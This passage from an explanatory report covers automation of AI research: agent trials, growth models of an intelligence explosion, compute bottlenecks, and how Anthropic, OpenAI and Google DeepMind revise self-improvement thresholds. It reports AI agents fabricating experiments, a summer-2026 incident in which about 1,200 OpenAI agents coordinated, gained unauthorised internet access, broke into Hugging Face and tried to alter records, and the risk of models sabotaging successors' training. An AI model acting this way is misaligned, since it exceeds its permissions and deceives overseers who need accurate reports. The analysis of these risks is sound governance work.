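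How much these findings matter for self-improvement depends on what AI developers' research consists of. If most progress comes from raising well-defined scores, such as the speed of a training program or the results of a post-training recipe, agents can already do much of it, and people only have to supply the scores and catch cheating. If progress depends on questions like the two in the NeurIPS papers, the agents of mid-2026 could do the engineering and little more. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the research is of each kind.

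### Newer agents

Later tests have mostly found the same division. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* ("Nine AI agents tested in autonomous research on open questions", 2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder, describes a test based on questions from American national laboratories. GPT-6 Astra did best, but none of the 135 papers the agents submitted met all of the experts' requirements. Of these papers, 114 failed an integrity check, and several agents reported experiments they had never run.

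*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger trial that gave a better picture of the agents' honesty. Across 35 laboratories, 936 agents did research for twelve weeks, and about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the experiments trained or examined small language models, so other agents could check a result by running the code. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours.

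The agents in that trial were reliable checkers when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) also reports that their research was rigorous but still needed human guidance. Reliable checking is useful even without new ideas, because the agents in Epoch AI's test produced claims that somebody had to verify one by one. If other agents can do that work, a laboratory can use many more agents whose research is unreliable.

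*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models, the strongest public ones of late 2026, and four others on ordinary tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI studies AI rather than building it, so its tasks may differ from a developer's. Testing whether these models can invent a training method will require a new human invention for comparison, because the earlier models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 already knew the old one.

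## Why full automation would differ from partial automation

In the experiments of 2026, agents did nearly all of the engineering, but they still needed people to choose good questions and recognise dead ends. Although this work may take only a small fraction of a project's hours, there are two reasons to think that automating it would change a lot. First, even a small human share can slow the whole project, however fast the AI gets. Second, once research needs no people, better software directly enlarges the research workforce.

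### The limit set by people's share of the work

Suppose AI takes over a share p of a project, measured by the time that work used to take and not by lines of code, and does it s times as fast. People do the rest at their old speed. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole project:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In a 100-hour project with p = 0.9 and s = 10, AI does 90 hours' worth of work in 9 hours and people still need 10, so the project takes 19 hours and the speedup is about 5.3. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, people would still need those 10 hours, and the speedup would be 10. When p reaches 1, the term 1 − p becomes zero, so the speedup equals s and is no longer limited by the time people need.

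| Share done by AI | AI 10 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100 percent | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

Automating the last one percent of the work raises the overall speedup only from 9.2 to 10 if AI is ten times as fast as people, but from 91 to 1,000 if AI is a thousand times as fast. The case for setting the threshold at full automation is therefore much stronger for very fast AI than for the tools of 2026.

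The law assumes that people keep working on the same project, but they could take on more projects and spend the whole day on the part that AI cannot do. Anthropic expects something like this, and argues that progress would compound even if Claude never developed good research judgement, because each person would steer far more work. But a researcher who used to spend 5 percent of her time choosing directions can steer at most twenty times as many projects. Anthropic has run into such limits in code review, and its staff, working with Claude, have also come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

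### When software supplies the research labour

A company that still needs human researchers has to hire them one at a time. After full automation, AI systems do the research, so halving the compute needed to run a model doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run.

The initial workforce could be enormous. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated its size from the number of tokens a company can generate. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion a day, and models used about 500,000 on research tasks of up to eight hours. That is enough to do the daily work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than present models and that all the capacity OpenAI now needs for its customers goes to research instead.

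To work out what such a workforce would do to the pace of progress, economists adapt a model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt = c × L^a × A^(1−b)

Here A is the level of the software, such as how much it can do with a given amount of computing power, and t is time, so dA/dt is the speed at which the software improves. L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra labour helps. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If a is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, each doubling of A takes the same staff twice as long as the one before.

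Under full automation the software supplies the labour, so L is proportional to A. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = C × A^(a−b)

where C is another constant. If a is larger than b, growth speeds up as the software improves. If a is smaller, growth slows down, and if the two are equal, A grows at a steady percentage rate.

The following figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They set b at 1 and the first doubling of A at six months.

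| Who does the research | Doubling time after five doublings | Time taken by the first five |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed human staff | 16 years | 15 years 6 months |
| The software, with a = 0.8 | 12 months | 3 years 4 months |
| The software, with a = 1.2 | 3 months | 1 year 11 months |

Real companies avoid the outcome in the first row by hiring more people and buying more chips. The second row counts against Good's 1965 claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. With a at 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last even though AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues make this objection to Good directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In their models, full automation need not accelerate progress if ideas get harder to find fast enough or another input runs short.

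In the third row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he treats such a result as a sign that the model must stop matching reality before then.

### Estimates of the feedback

Growth speeds up if the ratio a/b, which researchers usually call r, is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for three kinds of AI by comparing software progress with the number of research papers. The central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90 percent interval ran from 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning extended well below 1.

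Chan and colleagues averaged these results, which gave a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, and used 4.5 months as the first doubling time. With these values, each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as it is now after about a year and a half. The paper's 22 authors, who include Clark of Anthropic and Pachocki of OpenAI, call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

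An a of 1.40 is suspicious, because it means twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast. Economists usually cap a at 1 to allow for duplicated work. If a were 1 and the ratio stayed the same, b would be about 0.72 and the tenfold pace would arrive after roughly 23 months instead of 17. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the ratio.

The paper counts are less reliable because counting papers on language misses some of the effort behind language models. These models rely on residual connections, a technique that drew heavily on work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also warn that the formula was made for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a hundredfold.

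Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, dealt with the uncertainty by running the model many times with different values. They assumed a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. In about 60 percent of the runs, at least three years of progress happened within one year, and in about 20 percent, at least ten years did. These percentages mostly reflect the ranges of values they chose.

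### Limited computing power

AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Better software can multiply the researchers without supplying a single extra chip. Ho and Whitfill estimated that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the research effort at a leading company, judging by what companies spend. If so, extra labour counts for only a third as much as the simple model assumes, and the condition for acceleration becomes

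(1 − e) × a/b > 1

where e is the share of research effort that comes from computing power. With e at two-thirds, the range of 1.2 to 1.9 falls to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress fades. Redwood Research's guess for e was 0.45, which gives a range of about 0.7 to 1.05. A modest change in one poorly known number therefore moves the estimates from clearly below the threshold to just about reaching it.

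Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power. They collected data on wages, chip prices, staff numbers and computing use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. On the simplest reading, labour and computing are good substitutes, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Any value above 1 means that plentiful labour can make up for scarce chips.

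But an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one. If researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models, the relevant price is that of one such experiment, which rose faster than wages because the models kept growing. Under this assumption, the estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

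The data are too limited to show which reading is right. There were only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used about nine times as much computing power as its final training runs. The size of this ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

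Software progress may accelerate greatly even if computing power is a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard formula in which labour and computing power are both needed but can partly replace each other. In this formula, if computing power is fixed, an unlimited supply of AI researchers speeds up software progress by at most a factor of about 32. At that pace, a year's worth of progress takes eleven or twelve days.

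### Slow training runs and work that cannot run in parallel

A company can put a faster kernel to use the same day, but it has to train a new model before that model can do any research. Chan and colleagues say that the largest training runs can take three months or more. This is hard to reconcile with their projection, in which the third doubling takes less than three months and the ninth about two weeks. For the projection to hold, either each new model would have to bring several doublings at once, or much of the progress would have to come without a full training run. To get around this, they suggest repeatedly improving one model in post-training and making training more efficient, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how far either can go.

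Ord bases his analysis on this delay, the generation time. The standard equations assume that each gain feeds back instantly, whereas he models improvement as a series of separate rounds. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into a year, so the software cannot become infinitely good by any date, however large the gain per round. It could still improve faster than exponentially.

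He considers it quite plausible that AI would first shorten the rounds, so growth would speed up. Once the rounds reached their minimum length, growth would continue at a fast but steady percentage rate until the software approached some ceiling. Growth would therefore accelerate while people were leaving the process, and stop accelerating at about the time automation was complete.

Ord also warns that measurements may not show which path a company is on. Near the threshold, small differences in the feedback lead to very different outcomes, and existing measures of AI ability are rough. He suggests requiring companies to report how long their rounds take, which is easier to measure than r.

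Even a very large workforce has to divide up its work. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so a million researchers would still have to make those discoveries in order. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that limits on dividing and recombining research could delay explosive growth even after full automation.

Cunningham and colleagues add a difficulty that resembles Amdahl's law. If training a model involves two processes and AI gets better at improving only one of them, progress speeds up only until that process uses almost no computing power. Further progress then depends on improving the other.

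### Acceleration with people still at work

These objections mean that full automation is not enough for an explosion, and it may not be necessary either. Let m be the share of research tasks that AI performs, and suppose research effort depends on AI labour to the power m and human labour to the power 1 − m. If human labour stays constant, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(am−b), and progress accelerates once m exceeds b/a. With Chan and colleagues' averages, that threshold is about 72 percent.

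This formula gives a generous estimate because it lets plentiful AI labour make up for scarce human labour, which Amdahl's law does not allow. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In their simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. But they caution in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the process could take many decades if the feedback is only just strong enough.

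Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive research becomes when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. This way, they don't have to say how much of the work AI has taken over. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating, even with no growth in staff or chips, if each point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent.

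For the actual figure, they used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Claude Code appeared, and

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9 percent a point. Kwa's lower estimate of a 2.5-fold gain would make it 6 percent. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have taken a gain of about ninefold. So the feedback was probably too weak to sustain itself, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger, and an average over more than a year could hide a recent rise. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

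Ord makes a simpler case against waiting for full automation. If AI made research ten times as fast and the feedback never strengthened, the curve of progress would keep its shape, but each year would bring a decade's worth of advances. He thinks this alone could be dangerously fast. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup is possible with people still doing 5 percent of the original work, as long as AI does the rest 19 times as fast.

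Oversight would have to keep up with faster development. If outside testers need two months to examine a model and development runs at ten times its earlier pace, the company makes what used to be twenty months' progress in that time, and the testers' report covers a model that is several generations old. AI could also speed up some of the testing. Chan and colleagues expect defence to keep pace with attack more easily in computer security than in biology, where a virus spreads by itself but people have to manufacture and deliver each dose of vaccine.

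METR estimated a twofold speedup for Anthropic in October 2026, still well short of tenfold. But some failures of control do not depend on speed or on a closed loop. Chan and colleagues describe an incident from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 internal agents to work separately on security tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. At the time, people were still setting OpenAI's research priorities.

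## Self-improvement thresholds in company safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework listing abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards such a model would need. All three include a capability threshold for AI that carries out or speeds up AI research. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have adopted one.

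In principle, a written threshold could be the fire alarm that Yudkowsky thought AI would never have, because a company that has agreed on a signal in advance doesn't have to argue about whether it counts. This works only if the company can tell when a model has crossed the threshold and doesn't keep moving the threshold as its models get closer. Anthropic has found it hard to tell when a model has crossed, and it has rewritten its threshold for AI research four times since adding it in October 2024.

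### Anthropic's first threshold, for a model that copies itself

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, drawing on work by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now called METR). The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2 needed only level 2. A later model would need level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help.

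A model met the threshold for self-copying if it had a 50 percent success rate on a list of tasks, or could reach that rate after further training costing less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The tasks covered the basic skills a model would need to gather resources and keep itself running if nobody tried to stop it. The definition did not include skill at AI research.

Level 3 required security good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the model's weights and governments could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards, and it expected level 3 to be a real constraint within a year or two. In a footnote, it wrote that the fact other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

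### Automating an entry-level researcher

In October 2024, the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reduced self-copying from a threshold to a checkpoint, which would prompt more testing but not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more, and that it no longer thought such abilities needed level 3 safeguards.

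The same version added the first threshold for AI research. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or by dramatically accelerating "effective scaling", which is growth in training compute, counting better algorithms as extra compute. Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress, at the average 2018–2024 rate, within one year. It estimated that rate at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or very roughly a thousandfold, in one year. Anthropic set the threshold because rapid advances could outpace its ability to evaluate them.

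The new threshold replaced the old one rather than tightening or loosening it, because the two covered different abilities. A model could be good at renting servers and copying itself onto them but useless as a researcher, or the other way round.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the new threshold in two. The first, AI R&D-4, was the ability to automate the entry-level job. It required level 3 security and a written "affirmative case" that identified the main dangers from a model with goals of its own and explained how the company had dealt with them. The second, AI R&D-5, was the ability to cause dramatic acceleration, and it required at least level 4 security. Two months later Anthropic said the danger at AI R&D-4 was that the model might sabotage the company from inside while doing its job, and that this danger generally did not depend on anyone stealing the model.

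The lower threshold was fairly concrete, since Anthropic employs entry-level researchers and knows what they do, but it still became hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Models were scoring near the top of most of its tests, so the tests could no longer distinguish a model just below the threshold from one that had crossed it.

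Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job, either already or after three months of modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes how Anthropic used the result. From the finding that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace junior staff, Anthropic inferred that the risk of its models automating any kind of research was very low. An error in the survey would therefore also affect that conclusion.

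Despite its doubts, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The report served much of the purpose of the affirmative case, but Anthropic did not concede that the model had crossed the threshold.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Two weeks later, on 24 February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect without the entry-level researcher threshold. Its single threshold for automated research covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of "large, top-tier teams" in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. As a working test, Anthropic asked whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year.

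This raised the threshold for AI research. The old policy had a lower and a higher threshold, and the new policy kept only something like the higher one. A model that could do everything a new researcher does would have crossed the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, but it would not cross the new one unless it also roughly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic conceded in the new policy that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, which is the kind of threshold AI R&D-4 had been.

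Anthropic said that it could not yet specify in advance which tests would show that a model was dangerous, and that fixed lists of safeguards had proved too rigid. It now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make for safety. That is a reasonable response to the trouble with Opus 4.6, where a precise-sounding threshold had come to depend on 16 people's opinions. But it is no easier to test whether a model has reached the new threshold, and models are much further from reaching it.

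Sabotage has a separate threshold. It applies to AI systems that a company relies on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act independently and deceptively, whether or not they speed up research. Anthropic had in mind models used inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

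### The end of the promise to pause

Version 3.0 also dropped Anthropic's promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. For each threshold, the policy now separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to carry out whatever happens from those it recommends to the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic had previously presented some of the recommendations as its own commitments.

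The two lists differ greatly at the automated research threshold. Developers are advised to make a strong argument that their models do not make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including users backed by the most powerful states and the company's own chief executive. Anthropic promises to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems, test its models' alignment, improve its search for ways around its safeguards, and publish the results subject to outside review. It describes these goals in detail but does not guarantee that they will make AI this advanced safe.

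Anthropic said its reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the best models. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is serious, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when fear of a "race to the bottom" led it not to make its standards depend on other companies' models. Since then, its estimate of whether others would follow has changed. Because Anthropic could always amend the policy, the original promise always depended on the company's willingness to keep it when doing so became difficult.

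Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases. If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

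Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards. Suppose Anthropic and that competitor are both a month from such a model. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and the second does not apply because the competitor is not safe. Anthropic said it expected this situation. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

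Both promises also apply only to models that cross the automated research threshold. Any change that made that threshold harder to reach would delay the point at which Anthropic's only commitments to delay take effect.

### What counts as doubling the pace

Readers soon noticed an ambiguity in version 3.0. Doubling the rate of progress could mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast, or only that researchers get twice as much done, which is easier. On 2 April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* specified that it meant capabilities improving twice as fast. It also restored a test based on replacing people, but set the threshold far higher than before. Models cross it if they could substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. That is close to full automation, where human work no longer limits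 the pace of progress.

The alternative is dramatic acceleration. Let R be the pace at which AI capabilities are improving and N the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.1 required

R ≥ 2N

and a plausible case that the automation of research or engineering was a substantial cause, so that continuing the trend could lead to even faster progress. As an example of what doubling means, Anthropic took a normal year in which training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a ninefold gain. Two such years in one would mean an 81-fold gain.

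This made the definition clearer, though not easier to measure, because nobody can observe N.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, added a second comparison. Let F be the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant AI help. The threshold now requires both

R ≥ 2N and R ≥ 2F

and continuing the trend must be "likely" to lead to greater acceleration, where version 3.1 had asked only whether it could.

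Suppose the best models used to gain 10 points a year on some index of ability. Ideas have since become harder to find, so the gain would now be 6 points without AI, but with AI's help it is 13. That is more than twice 6, so it meets the April requirement. It falls well short of the July requirement, which would be 20 points, twice the earlier yearly gain.

Anthropic said it did not want to count a case in which AI merely offset a slowdown from other causes, because progress would then most likely stay steady rather than accelerate out of control. It said the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize". This reason is sound if speed is the only danger, but in the example AI accounts for 7 of the 13 points, so the company would depend on its own models for more than half of its progress without having crossed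 its threshold for automated research. The second comparison is easier to check because F is on record, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach.

| Version | What crosses the threshold | What Anthropic would then require | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A model shows early signs of copying itself | Level 3 safeguards, with a pause if they are not ready | The first autonomy threshold |
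| 2.0 and 2.1, 2024–2025 | A model automates an entry-level researcher's job, or AI doubles the 2018–2024 pace | In version 2.1, a written case about misaligned goals, with level 3 security for the first and at least level 4 for the second | Replaced self-copying with AI research |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could double the 2018–2024 pace | Its own list of plans; a strong safety argument is only a recommendation unless a promise to delay applies | Raised the bar by removing the lower threshold |
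| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all research staff, or AI doubles the pace expected without it | As in 3.0 | Clarified the definition |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but the pace must also be double the fastest seen without AI | As in 3.0 | Raised the bar again |

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 puts Anthropic close to this line. If, as METR guessed, the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the earlier one. The ratio for the first comparison is then 2/1.2, or about 1.7. But METR would not have been surprised by a tripled pace, for which the same calculation gives 3/1.4, or about 2.1, which is over the line.

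This is rough, because AI was already helping during METR's earlier period and the 80 percent figure is a guess. Still, it suggests that the best outside evidence is not enough to determine whether Anthropic's models meet the numerical part of the definition.

### What Anthropic concluded about its 2026 models

Throughout 2026, Anthropic compared its models with its staff and with the trend in earlier models. In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model was still well below its engineers and was improving at the expected rate. METR's tests were consistent with this. Anthropic later rated Claude Opus 5 about equal to Mythos 5 at AI research and "not close" to substituting for its researchers and engineers.

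Being on trend is less reassuring than it sounds, because if the trend is steep, a model can match expectations and still be much closer to the threshold than the previous model was.

Anthropic also took a precaution that its policy did not require. According to the June card, as quoted in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion, it had limited how well Claude helps with requests to build frontier language models, such as work on pre-training pipelines or AI chip design. It cited "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Users cannot see when this limit applies. Anthropic therefore thought its models were useful enough in AI research to limit that help for outsiders, while judging them well short of the threshold for its own use.

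The fullest account came in August, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of 15 July, a week after the threshold changed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe the speed had doubled. The company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page report, found the company noticeably less confident in that rating than in February, because the best task-based tests could no longer be used to distinguish between models.

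The report also disclosed an internal Anthropic model called Model 2. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compares two measurements of it in his *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). On a general capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, about a month of normal progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 54.8 for the older Mythos Preview.

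Anthropic's policy does not set a score at which a model counts as a substitute for the staff, so a score of 62.8 percent neither crosses the threshold nor shows how far away it is. The fall in score from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 also suggests that the test does not simply track general ability. But the two measurements support different conclusions about Model 2, and the test of research work is more closely related to the threshold.

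Anthropic decided not to release Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was not slowing development more broadly. Mowshowitz suggests that the model might be too specialised to sell or too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic might not want to speed up others. Keeping the model inside the company limits misuse by outsiders but not self-improvement, since Anthropic's own researchers would use it to build the next one.

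In September Anthropic again rated the risk low, for Mythos 5.1, which it placed well below its researchers and engineers. It released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR published its estimate that the pace had doubled. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as noting that these were the company's first models since that assessment. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes the new system card's treatment of automated research under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

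Mowshowitz also objects more generally to how companies use thresholds. The original idea was that a company would commit in advance to doing Y if a model can do X. He now expects a company to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model looks dangerous without technically crossing one. He thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions have seemed good so far. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but he wants companies to honour them even when they think a case should not count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to exempt it.

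Anthropic's July change only partly fits that worry. The company published the new wording and its reason for the change, and nothing in the August report suggests that the old wording would have produced a different result. But Anthropic changed the rule as its models were getting closer to the threshold, when outsiders have the least reason to trust a company's judgement about its own rule.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

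OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, with four levels of risk from low to critical. The framework placed self-improvement under "model autonomy", together with a model's ability to acquire resources and escape from the company's control. OpenAI treated autonomy as a prerequisite for all three. One of the abilities that qualified a model as critical was conducting AI research without people, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the compute needed for the same result. OpenAI would not release a model that remained at the high level after safeguards, and would not continue developing one that remained at the critical level.

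In April 2025, OpenAI made self-improvement a separate risk category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the aim of the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The company also stopped distinguishing low from medium risk and moved self-replication to a list of research topics, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI had thus put a model's research ability ahead of its ability to copy itself, as Anthropic had done six months earlier.

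OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the High threshold at a model whose effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The Critical threshold is full automation of AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by either of two signs. One is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The other is several months in which generational improvements, such as the step from o1 to o3, take a fifth of the time they took in 2024, or about four weeks for that example. Either would be enough.

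At the High threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it releases the model. At the Critical threshold, it must do so even during development, whether or not it plans a release, and it must halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough. OpenAI therefore still promises to halt, a stricter commitment than any left in Anthropic's policy. However, it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly. OpenAI adopted this provision ten months before Anthropic made its own allowance for competition.

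OpenAI's 2025 change replaced a mixed category with a narrower one that is partly measurable. The fivefold speed-up can be checked against release dates, but only after months of very fast progress. It is also far higher than Anthropic's doubling, so a company that tripled its pace through automation might cross Anthropic's threshold while remaining below OpenAI's Critical level.

It is harder to tell whether a model has reached High. No one has given every researcher at a leading company a mid-career engineer and measured the effect, so there is no baseline to compare the model with. By OpenAI's count, its agents already worked more than three eight-hour days for each day of human labour in its research organisation. In hours, that amounted to several assistants per researcher, so reaching High depended on whether the agents were as good as a mid-career engineer. In July 2026, OpenAI judged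 that none of the GPT-5.6 models had reached High.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the company should not make this decision by itself. Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber dangers and for deliberate underperformance, but not for self-improvement. The essay also objects that OpenAI never defines "superhuman research-scientist" or says which safeguards would be sufficient at Critical. The missing definition is the more serious problem, because a company can always find some respect in which its model is not yet superhuman. The lack of specified safeguards matters less than it first appears, because a company that takes its promise literally has to stop until it specifies them.

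OpenAI has been more cautious about computer security. After testing a model later than GPT-5.6 Sol, it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability. In February, Anthropic had found AI R&D-4 increasingly hard to rule out but still recorded that Opus 4.6 was below it. How a company treats uncertainty can therefore matter as much as how it words the threshold.

### Google DeepMind's levels for machine-learning research

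Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The first version of its framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy and machine-learning research as separate domains, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. A model reached the first research level if it could significantly accelerate work at a leading laboratory, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. It reached the second if it could fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

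In February 2025 the company changed the first level to a substantial acceleration in AI progress as a whole, such as a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. The new bar may be much the same as the old one, even though the number is lower. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a combined ninefold gain. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress alone would fit three years of it into one, a 27-fold gain (3³). Multiplying that by the usual threefold growth in compute gives 81, the same as doubling the overall pace (9²). The second level became the ability to do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost as the people.

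The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* kept the second level but removed the number from the first. The revised first level requires that a model has been used to accelerate AI development and that progress has become substantially faster than in the past. This change made Google's definition vaguer, whereas Anthropic's revisions made its definition longer and more exact. The first level also cannot give advance warning, because it now describes something that has already happened.

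The levels call for stronger protection of the model's weights, with the stricter standard for full automation. Google DeepMind (2025) also extended its safety reviews, previously done before public release, to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. This was an important correction because a model can speed up AI research without ever being released.

In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework combined machine-learning research and misalignment into one domain and added lower "tracked" levels, including one for stealth and a model's awareness of its own situation. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers this an improvement overall, but criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability. Grouping the two dangers makes sense, as does Anthropic's sabotage threshold, because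 a model that does much of the research on its successors is also well placed to undermine them.

### Where AI-written code fits

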